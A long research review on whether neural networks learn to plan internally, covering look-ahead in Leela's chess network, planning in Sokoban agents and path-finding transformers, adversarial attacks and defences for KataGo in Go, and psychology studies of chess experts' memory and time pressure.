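The network showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles too. Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect, and in 61.6 per cent of cases, cutting the single link in L12H12 had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In one mate in two, the full network gave the right move a probability of 5.8 per cent, and cutting the link reduced it to 1.0 per cent.

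In 87.3 per cent of the overridden puzzles, the right line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead. It might have been trained to do this, if the search that supplied its targets also favours quiet moves in these positions. To test this, the researchers ran the original self-play search on each of these puzzles, with the settings used to generate the network's training data, and compared the search's visit counts with the network's output. They did the same for 23,601 puzzles that the full network solves.

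| | Overridden puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of the right move, layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of the right move, full network | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Average share of the search's visits on the right move | 93.1% | 95.3% |

If one of the overridden positions had come up in training, then, the target would have put nearly all its weight on the solution. The network is wrong by the standard of its own objective, so the failure lies in what the network learned and not in what the objective rewards. By the same standard, stopping at layer 13 would have been better in 77.5 per cent of these puzzles. (The selection accounts for part of this, because it picks cases where the last layer did harm.)

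Training as a whole could still be the cause despite this result. The network learned to reduce its average error over millions of self-play positions, and Sandmann and colleagues think that most likely none of these puzzles was among them. A preference for safe moves could lower the average error but occasionally lose a won game. Training on more positions like these puzzles might have corrected that preference.

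In 97.0 per cent of the overridden puzzles, the value output also favours the right move, giving the player a better winning chance after it than after the move the network chose. But the researchers got these two values by making each move on the board and running the network again, which is in effect a search one move deep. The result shows that the network can recognise a good position once it is there, but leaves open whether it had done so in the pass that chose the wrong move. This ability does explain why search corrects these mistakes so easily. With 8 positions evaluated per move, the full engine found the right move in 53.7 per cent of the overridden puzzles, and with 128 in 92.0 per cent.

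### Turning down caution

To test whether a preference for safety causes the overrides, Sandmann and colleagues took hand-written evaluation terms, such as king safety and threats, from an old version of Stockfish and calculated how much each shortened network's moves would change them on average. Up to the middle layers, the preferred moves tend to create threats and expose the enemy king. In later layers, they do more to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

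The researchers then used 10,000 positions from ordinary games to compute which direction in the activations makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats. They shifted the activations of layer 13 in the opposite direction on all 64 squares. On 10,000 mixed puzzles, the network then solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved before, which raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.5 per cent. With the same setting, it solved 71.7 per cent of the overridden puzzles, which had not been used to choose the setting.

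Pushing in random directions helped much less, so the gain depends on the direction. "Safety" may not be the right name for that direction, because steering by other Stockfish terms also helped somewhat. The best setting solved about a third of the mixed puzzles that no layer had solved without steering, so steering does more than restore answers that an earlier layer found and a later one lost. A higher puzzle score doesn't necessarily mean stronger play, as the puzzle-trained version of Leela showed.

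Lin and colleagues traced a similar failure in the position with the queen mate on h7. BT4 gives the mate a probability of 28.8 per cent, second to a pawn capture at 35.8 per cent. White also has a pawn on g2 that has nothing to do with the mate, and switching off the feature that detects this pawn raises the mate's probability to 90.6 per cent. The researchers conclude that the network overrates White's defensive position, which makes it less likely to choose the mate. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the effect itself. When they adjusted the features thought to be responsible, the probabilities changed by only two to four percentage points, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

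The overridden puzzles indirectly weaken one assumption behind the test on composed problems, that a network which has found a win will show it in its output. The link is indirect because p.b. looked at the value output, while the overrides affect the choice of move. The overridden puzzles also qualify the 2024 results. Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solves, where the signs of look-ahead always go together with the right move. The same signs appear when the network plays the wrong move, so if we found them in a new position, we could not tell from them what the network will play.

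The objection about patterns still applies, because Sandmann and colleagues looked for look-ahead with the same three methods as before. If h4 matters only as a condition in a learned pattern, then in an overridden puzzle a learned preference for safe moves outweighs a learned pattern for sacrifices, and no look-ahead calculation has been overridden.

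## Do networks learn to plan without a search to imitate?

Leela was trained on the visit counts of a tree search, so its look-ahead may come from imitating that search. Researchers can test this explanation by studying networks that had no search to imitate. If those networks also learn to plan, search targets are not necessary for planning, though they may still make it more likely.

### An agent that pushes boxes

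In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 900,000 generated levels with four boxes each. "Model-free" means that the networks had no model of the game to simulate moves with. They learned from rewards alone: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and a small penalty for every step.

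DRC(3,3), the design that did best overall, has three convolutional layers with memory and runs them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Its memory carries over to the next move, so a calculation can continue through the whole level, whereas Leela's network starts afresh in every position.

After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of new levels. A residual network with about 25 times as many parameters solved 96 per cent, and three networks with planning procedures built into their design solved 84, 57 and 56 per cent. On levels with seven boxes, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by only 3.5 per cent. On the hardest levels, a tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94 per cent in ten hours, while a larger DRC network without explicit search solved 80 per cent in less than 48 minutes.

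Guez and colleagues also made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The pause improved DRC networks' results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent, but did not help a simpler network whose memory had no grid layout. The researchers treated this benefit as a sign of planning, along with good generalisation and learning from few examples. All three describe behaviour, and a network with many heuristics might show them too.

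### Reading the plan from the activations

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines the internals of a DRC agent. It counts an agent as planning if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions.

They trained small probes to predict two things from the activations at each square, namely the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent stood still for five steps, the routes came closer to what it later did. In some levels, an obvious but blocked route appeared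 first and was then replaced by a longer one.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations along the short route, and the direction of travel at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then took the long route to solve the level.

| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Same, random directions | Box's route | Same, random directions |
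|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates with random directions varied widely between repetitions, so the result for boxes in layer 1 is not very convincing. In layer 3, the difference is too large for general disruption of the network to explain.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also suggest why standing still helps the agent. In levels where the first box can block the rest, the agent tends to push it onto a target about four steps too early, and standing still for six steps at the start prevents this. Trained agents sometimes gain time on their own by walking in circles before a push they cannot undo. While they circle, the plan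 changes 60 per cent faster than at other times.

### Routes that grow from both ends

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the plan without probes. DRC(3,3) keeps 32 numbers per square in each layer. Many have a simple meaning, such as "a box on this square will go right", and the researchers call these path channels.

Suppose a box is in column 1 of a corridor and its target is in column 5. The finished plan has the "right" channel active in columns 1 to 4. The network first activates column 1, because the box is there, and column 4, because it is next to the target. Its weights then copy activation to neighbouring squares, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two parts meet. Other weights pass activation from "right" to "down" or "up", so a route can turn a corner.

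Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation, which the same weights carry back along the route until it disappears. If a box has two possible routes, the channels for their directions suppress each other and only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active after the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression.

They also erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute the channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

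This evidence counters the objection about patterns better than the chess experiments do. A network that had only stored configurations from its 10 × 10 training levels should fail on a much larger board. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. This was only one level, and the agent needed the change to solve it, but the change worked because they understood how the network builds its plan. They found the same kinds of weights in four other training runs.

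### Does the agent compare its plans?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC agent does not search, because they could not find a value for each plan in its activations. The benefit of extra steps also did not depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine in a level. Bush and colleagues saw the agent abandon bad routes and said its method resembled a bidirectional search that extends many routes in parallel.

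The later work on path channels supports part of each view. The network represents competing routes at the same time and chooses between them by the strength of their activation, which Taufeeque and colleagues compare to an estimate of value. But this strength doesn't reflect a route's length, although training penalised every step. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect the box to the target sooner in the computation. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The network therefore evaluates mainly whether a route is open.

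Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a learned model that searches for actions or plans that score well on an internally represented objective. This conclusion follows if we accept activation strength as the score. A stricter definition requires the network to predict how good each outcome would be, and the evidence for that is incomplete.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

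Transformers that find paths are simpler, and researchers can trace their computation almost completely. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on binary trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's edges in random order, followed by the goal and the root, and the network has to output the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

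Suppose a tree has the edges 5→7, 1→3, 5→2 and 1→5, with root 1 and goal 7. The first layer labels each edge's endpoint with the name of the node the edge comes from. The next layer starts at 7 and finds its parent, 5, and the layer after that finds the parent of 5, the root. The first step from the root is therefore to 5. With one layer for preparation and one per edge, six layers can climb five edges.

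To test this account, the researchers replaced the output of a layer's attention head with the same head's output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height. If the head only supplies the name of that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept nearly 100 per cent of its performance. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel and joins the pieces. If that is not enough, it falls back on a heuristic that checks whether the current node's children are leaves.

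This network computes several steps before it outputs one, but it hardly needs to compare alternatives. A node can have two children but only one parent, so there is only one possible step at each point when working backwards from the goal. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the same asymmetry to show how a one-layer transformer can learn the task if it writes out its steps. The transformer first writes the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it.

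The tree transformer is also a less clean comparison with Leela than the Sokoban agent is, because it learned from correct paths, the same output a search would have returned. But since there is only one correct path, every search algorithm would have produced the same training data, so the network cannot have learned its method from traces of a particular search.

### Graphs too large for the network

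In a general graph, nodes can have several incoming edges, so working backwards no longer avoids a choice between paths. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues, 2024) found that small transformers can learn to search such graphs if the training examples are well chosen. The network computes, for all nodes in parallel, the set of nodes reachable from each one. Each layer enlarges these sets, and the number of nodes the network can search grows exponentially with the number of layers.

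But the transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew. Adding parameters did not solve this, and neither did letting the network write out its search step by step.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, give an explanation for a related task, deciding whether two nodes are connected. Let A be a matrix with a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair, and let I be the identity matrix. Then the entry of

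(I + A)^k

for nodes i and j is positive exactly when a path of at most k edges joins them. A simplified transformer can compute such powers, and each layer can triple the distance covered, so L layers suffice for graphs in which no two connected nodes are more than 3^L edges apart. Three layers reach 27 edges and four reach 81.

Whether the network learns this algorithm depends on its training examples. Ye and colleagues prove that graphs within the limit push the network towards the algorithm, and graphs beyond it towards a heuristic based on how many neighbours each node has. When they trained only on graphs within the limit, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the exact algorithm.

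The labels were equally correct in both cases, so the kind of target did not determine whether the network learned an algorithm or a heuristic. If chess networks behave similarly, a network trained on search results should learn to look ahead when its layers can complete the calculation and learn shortcuts when they can't. That would fit Leela's declining success on longer mates, but nobody has proved an equivalent result for chess.

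### A rhyme chosen before the line

Language models provide evidence of planning outside games and puzzles. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it. Candidate words are already active in the network at the end of the previous line, and suppressing the chosen word makes the model write a line with a different ending.

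Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations from this work hold only for the prompts studied, while an analysis of weights applies to all inputs. The model had no tree search to imitate, but it did learn from text by people, many of whom must have planned their rhymes.

### What the cases have in common

| | Are there several candidates? | Does the network compare them? | Does more computation help? |
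|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | Yes, competing routes | Partly, mainly by whether a route is open | Yes, with extra steps before the first move |
| Tree transformer | Rarely, since each node has one parent | Hardly, as only one path fits | Each layer climbs one more edge |
| Graph transformer | Yes, it follows all branches | No, it only records what is reachable | More layers reach further, but writing out steps did not fix failures on large graphs |
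| Language model writing rhymes | Yes, several words | Unclear | Unclear |

Only the Sokoban agent clearly combines competing plans with a way of choosing between them, and it learned from rewards alone. A network can therefore learn to plan without imitating a search. But the agent's memory and the Sokoban grid suit its method unusually well, since each move changes only nearby squares and the agent can extend a route from one square to the next. In chess, an opponent can refute a plan, and Leela's network has to account for this in a single forward pass.

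These differences also prevent us from estimating how much search targets contribute to Leela's look-ahead. That would require comparing two networks with the same design and training positions, one trained with search targets and one without, which none of the studies above does. Guez and colleagues came closest when they trained their Sokoban networks a second time to imitate an expert policy. The larger network was again better at generalising, this time in predicting the expert's actions in new levels, but they did not look for plans inside the networks. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that a network trained without search could also discard correct solutions as Leela does, but does not test this experimentally.

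DRC(3,3) would be a good network for the missing test, because researchers already know where it stores its plans. One copy could learn from rewards and another from the visit counts of a tree search on the same levels. The second copy would have to train on positions the first one reaches, so that different positions could not explain a difference in their path channels.

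## Where does a search-trained network break down?

A network learns most about the positions that come up often in its training games. Training minimises an average loss,

Σ d(s)·l(s)

where l(s) is the network's loss on position s and d(s) is the share of training examples that show s. If a position never occurs, d(s) is zero and the network can misjudge it at no cost.

In self-play, the program's own moves determine d(s). Lost games correct a mistaken value only if the opponent exploits the mistake, and the opponent uses the same network. If the network overrates the safety of some formation, neither side has much reason to attack it, so the game results don't correct the error.

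Such errors also barely affect ratings. Suppose a program misjudges a position that comes up in one game out of 10,000, and always loses that game. Against equally strong opponents, this would lower its rating by about 0.03 Elo points. But an opponent who could bring the position about on purpose would win every game. Leela's endgame error rates are also averages, so they have the same limitation.

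### Training a program to beat one opponent

Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how far this holds in practice by training programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

The attacker learned through AlphaZero's training loop, with two main changes. First, it played every training game against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Second, its tree search used KataGo's policy network to choose KataGo's moves. This required running KataGo's network on any position the search reached, but the attack did not use the network's weights. The attacker started from random weights and first faced an early version of KataGo without search, then later versions, and finally the latest version with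 increasing amounts of search.

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory. Human players would agree that such stones are lost, but under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, the territory doesn't count until KataGo captures them. KataGo passed anyway, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead. Letting KataGo search with 32 simulations per move prevented this, and so did a hand-written rule against passing early.

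The researchers added that rule and trained a second attacker, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation. The new attack also worked without the rule:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human player when it runs more than 128 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The attacker played at a beginner's level when the public could challenge it on a Go server. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so a single rating for each player can't describe all of these results.

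### A ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. In the second attack, the attacker places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. An amateur would save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the ring is lost. It often estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until just before the capture.

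David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. This gives the right total along a line of stones, but in a ring the count can go round more than once. Suppose, for illustration, that a ring of 12 stones has 2 liberties and each layer passes the count one stone further in both directions. After 36 layers, the count has gone round three times each way, and the ring appears to have about 12 liberties. The actual network had 40 blocks of layers, enough for the count to go round several times. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Go has been un-solved* estimates that such a shortcut works in over 99.9 per cent of cases. If so, self-play would put little pressure on the network to replace it.

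Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with a ring in only one of them. The change hardly affected the score and left the best moves the same, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself triggers the error, though it doesn't establish that repeated counting is the cause.

People can carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the attacking program's games and beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 simulations per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs, so the weakness isn't limited to one network.

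### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. Five months later, the original attacker lost all 400 games against the new network, which used 1,600 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of its games against the same network using 4,096 simulations per move.

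In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks. A retrained ring attack won 65 per cent of games against the strongest network from December 2023 at 4,096 simulations. They also found a new attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and cannot capture one back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations.

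Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, and by May 2024 their success rates had fallen to 3 per cent and 0 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older attacker, which won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations by building a larger ring. The retraining took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the May 2024 network, although training the older attacker had already taken more than that.

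The second defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against, but the newest attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations. All the attackers used rings. The defended network also got weaker in ordinary play, losing 66 per cent of its games to the network it had started from.

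The attackers took 18 times as much computation to train as the defences, so KataGo was trained against only nine of them, counting the original. That was not enough to make it robust, but Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might still work.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer trained on its own self-play games, because Wu's explanation relies partly on convolutional layers. The researchers estimate that the transformer reaches the level of the best human players with 32,768 simulations per move, but a retrained ring attack won 78 per cent of games against it at 65,536 simulations. A much deeper transformer might do better, but convolution can't be the whole explanation. The researchers consider self-play training a likely remaining cause.

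The transformer was also weak at the flying dagger, a very complicated corner opening, apparently because of missing training data. KataGo had learned the opening with the help of hand-made training positions, which the transformer did not have. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the weakness appeared in the transformer's game against the professional Ryan Li.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists attacks on KataGo among the flaws of programs trained like AlphaZero, citing earlier research. Tseng and colleagues tested no network later than May 2024, when KataGo began to release larger ones, so it is unclear whether the larger networks would withstand a newly trained attacker.

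### Why more search doesn't fix it

KataGo could miss the move that saves its ring for three reasons:

- The policy network gives the move too low a prior, so the search hardly tries it.
- The value network misjudges the positions that follow.
- The search is too shallow to reach the capture, which would expose the other two errors.

The policy network is clearly wrong in these positions, since KataGo loses every game without search. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion simulations in five positions where it had its last chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five. A low prior on the first move alone is unlikely to explain these failures. If an untried move starts at 0 and its rival is worth 0.4, as in the earlier example, a billion simulations are enough to try any first move with a prior above about 0.0013 per cent.

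A wrong value can do more lasting damage because the search uses the same network to choose the opponent's replies. If the network rates the ring as safe, surrounding it looks like a waste of moves for the opponent, so the search runs few simulations of the lines that would reveal the danger.

Wang and colleagues also varied the length of the search in positions that KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations per move. They first tested ten positions from games against an older version of the attacker, then six more in which the capture came only three moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it. The table shows how often KataGo ranked a winning move first.

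| Simulations | Ten positions | Six positions with capture in three moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

In the sixth short position, one million simulations were not enough, but 2.5 million were. Following a single line for three moves takes only a few simulations, so these searches could easily have reached the capture. They explored other lines instead, as we would expect if the network misjudged the ring.

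Depth does affect which attacks still work against a longer search. In the fully trained attacker's wins against KataGo at 10 million simulations, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 at 1,600 simulations. One commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work on defences, thought that some of the newer attacks succeed by delaying the collapse beyond what the network can foresee.

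That fits one of the attacks on the network from the second defence, whose success rate fell from 81 per cent at 512 simulations to 4 per cent at 4,096. It fits the large-ring attack on the May 2024 network less well, since that attack won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations and still won 56 per cent at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also found that extra search helped KataGo less against the strongest attackers than against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search.

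The evidence therefore suggests that the failure comes mainly from a wrong value estimate, that a wrong policy makes it worse, and that limited search fails to correct it. The evidence doesn't fully separate the effects of value and policy, because further training on ring positions changed both. A direct test would correct only one of the two outputs and rerun the same search.

### What the failures rule out

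KataGo's training searches were not deep enough in these positions to find the capture, so a network that copied them perfectly would have learned the same mistake. The failure therefore doesn't show that the network copied its expert badly. If it perfectly copied a search deep enough to find the capture, it would save the ring.

A general planner inside the network should also save the ring, at least when the capture is three moves away. Cruz found signs that Leela's chess network looks up to seven moves ahead in some puzzles, so three moves need not be too many for a forward pass. However, a planner that has learned to follow moves may still misjudge the positions they lead to. KataGo's tree search is a planner, and it loses the ring largely because it misjudges the positions it reaches. The ring attack is therefore evidence against perfect planning inside the network, but not against less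 reliable planning. In some chess puzzles, Leela's network showed signs of look-ahead and still played the wrong move, which is also consistent with unreliable planning.

People also have blind spots in unfamiliar positions, and strong chess players can become fixed on a familiar solution. Although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring weakness before they did. The comparison with people is uneven, because an opponent can't search for a human champion's weaknesses over millions of games in which the champion learns nothing.

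Tseng and colleagues propose a fairer standard. A program fails it if, at some point in a game, a person of ordinary skill could take over for a few moves and, without hindsight, consistently do much better. All the defended programs failed, because an amateur could stop the attacks practically every time. A player who understands one ring attack can almost certainly stop the others too, but KataGo kept losing to new variants after training on the old ones.

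## Do human chess experts store the results of past calculation?

Anthony and colleagues modelled expert iteration on the idea that when people learn board games, slow study of many positions gradually improves their quick judgement. If the idea is right, strong players can recall the results of past calculation within seconds. Many of the experiments psychologists have run on chess players since the 1940s are relevant to this question.

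### What a master sees in five seconds

In work published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied players as they thought aloud about a move. He found no large difference between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. According to Chase and Simon's summary in *Perception in Chess* (1973), masters were very good at picking the right moves to examine, while weaker players spent much of their time on the consequences of bad ones. In de Groot's view, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

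De Groot also showed players an unfamiliar position for about five seconds, then asked them to set it up from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly. Chase and Simon repeated this test with a master, a good amateur (class A in the American rating system) and a beginner. The table gives the average share of pieces each player placed correctly after one look.

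| Positions | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle games from books and magazines | 62% | 34% | 18% |
| Puzzles from master games | 81% | 49% | 33% |

The researchers then placed the same kinds of pieces on the board at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master's advantage on real positions did not come simply from a better memory.

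Chase and Simon explained the result with chunks, groups of pieces that a player recognises as a unit. Short-term memory holds only about five items, so a master who remembers 20 pieces must fit four or five into each item, which is possible only if the groups are already familiar. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, the researchers filmed players copying a position that stayed in view. Players rarely paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after a single glance, so Chase and Simon treated a longer pause in the memory test as the start of a new chunk.

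The master recognised four of the nine puzzle positions, but he was only slightly more accurate on those, placing 83 per cent of the pieces correctly compared with 79 per cent in the other five. He must have remembered familiar parts of positions more than whole positions, and a player needs this memory for parts to use past experience on a new board.

The study included only one master, and later experiments with more players changed some details. Strong players recalled even random boards slightly better than weaker players did. Players also recalled positions less well when they were mirrored, which suggests that a chunk consists of particular pieces on particular squares. A common estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks.

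Chunks alone could not explain how much the best players remember. In *Templates in Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players ranging from class A to grandmaster up to five positions for five seconds each. The players recalled a smaller percentage of the pieces with each added board, but the experts still remembered more pieces than they could have if short-term memory held only a few chunks. Gobet and Simon proposed that common chunks grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots that a player can quickly fill with whatever varies. The core might be the pawns and castled king of a familiar opening, and a slot might hold the square of one bishop.

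A template can also bring to mind moves and plans that suit the position. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (Gobet, 1997) includes this process in a computer model called SEARCH, which uses recognition to suggest a move, simulates the resulting position, and then applies recognition to that position. With 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster's knowledge, templates supply 62 per cent of the moves the model generates, chunks 23 per cent and general rules of thumb 15 per cent. Nobody has measured these percentages in a grandmaster.

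### Playing with less time

A short time limit almost switches off a chess player's search, though not completely, as researchers can do with AlphaGo Zero. In *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning*, Anthony, Tian and Barber likewise compare the network to a person playing blitz and the search to a person with plenty of time.

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played several matches against four to eight strong opponents at once, which left him little time for each move. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon calculated that he played about 100 Elo points below his tournament strength. They considered this a slight drop and concluded that recognition matters more than look-ahead. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas doubt that the drop was slight,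 because it would have taken Kasparov from first place in the world to around tenth.

Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, compared players' ratings with their results in blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variance in ratings (a correlation of 0.9), although players had less than 5 per cent of the usual time. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 200 points, predictions from blitz results at that correlation would typically be off by about 87 points.

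The correlation shows that players who are good at slow chess are also good at fast chess, but not how much strength they lose when they play fast. If every player became 300 points weaker in blitz, their ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. The players who calculate best may also calculate fastest, in which case blitz measures calculation too.

Chabris and Hearst (2003) therefore looked at the quality of the moves. They used a strong chess program to find blunders by top grandmasters who had played both classical games and the rapid and blindfold games of the Monaco tournaments. A blunder was a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, gives their results:

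| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Rapid, without seeing the board | Under 30 seconds | 7.63 |

In games of 40 moves, a player would blunder about once in five classical games and once in fewer than four rapid games. Chabris and Hearst took this as evidence for the importance of search, but Gobet drew the opposite conclusion, because players had less than a sixth of the time in rapid games and made only 36.5 per cent more blunders. He argued that they should have played much worse if calculation were the key to their strength. He also pointed out that top players lose more games through small errors than through blunders, and that a few players may have made most of the blunders.

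Strength does not fall steeply when search gets shorter, even in programs that plainly depend on search, though Gobet's argument assumes that it should. The 2026 self-play chess program gained almost 1,600 points from search and lost only 137 of them when it ran a tenth of the simulations. At the same rate, it would lose about 107 points from a sixfold cut, which is close to Kasparov's loss. The grandmasters still had up to half a minute per move, so their results show how much the last few minutes of thought add, but not how much the first few seconds do.

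If strong chess players rely more on recognition than weak players do, their advantage should survive when both have less time. Van Harreveld and colleagues tested this on games from an online chess server and world championship matches, but found that ratings predicted results less well as the time limits got shorter. They concluded that slow thinking is at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. However, hurried players may also make more random mistakes, which would make results harder to predict whatever the players rely on.

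To test the benefit of thinking, Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave expert players complex positions and varied how long they had to choose a move. The results suggested that even experts do better when they think than when they rely on intuition, according to eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012).

How much thinking helps depends on the position. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, measured this by the value of computation,

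ΔU = U(move chosen after a deep search) − U(move chosen at first sight)

where U is the probability of winning according to the deep search. They used Stockfish at depth 15 for the deep search and at depth 1 for the first impression. From Lichess games they picked two positions that had come up more than 12,000 times each. In one of them ΔU was 0, because the obvious move was also the best. In the other it was about 0.15, so a player who found the better move gained 15 percentage points.

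With more time, players thought longer in both positions, but the increase was much larger in the position with the hidden move, and their moves improved only in that position. Weaker players improved a great deal. Stronger players improved too, but they already chose good moves at the strictest time limit. We would expect this pattern if stronger players had stored what weaker players still have to calculate. But there were only two positions, both so common that the stronger players may have seen them before, so the results can't separate general skill from memory of a particular position.

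### Plans that end in a stored value

Psychologists often describe the difference between habit and planning by what a person has stored. In the simplest model of habit, a person stores a value Q for each action and adjusts it after every result r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Suppose that a chess player's favourite opening has always won, so that Q is 1, and opponents then find a refutation. With α = 0.1, the opening's value is still 0.35 after ten straight losses. A planner who works through the refutation gives up the opening at once, but has to repeat the calculation each time, while a habit takes no effort to use.

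A person can combine the two by planning a few steps ahead and using a stored value for the position at the end. For a plan of d steps, the estimate is

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_d + V(s_d)

where the r's are rewards along the way and V(s_d) is the stored value of the last state. In a board game there are no rewards until someone wins, so a short plan depends almost entirely on V. AlphaZero's search uses its value network in the same way.

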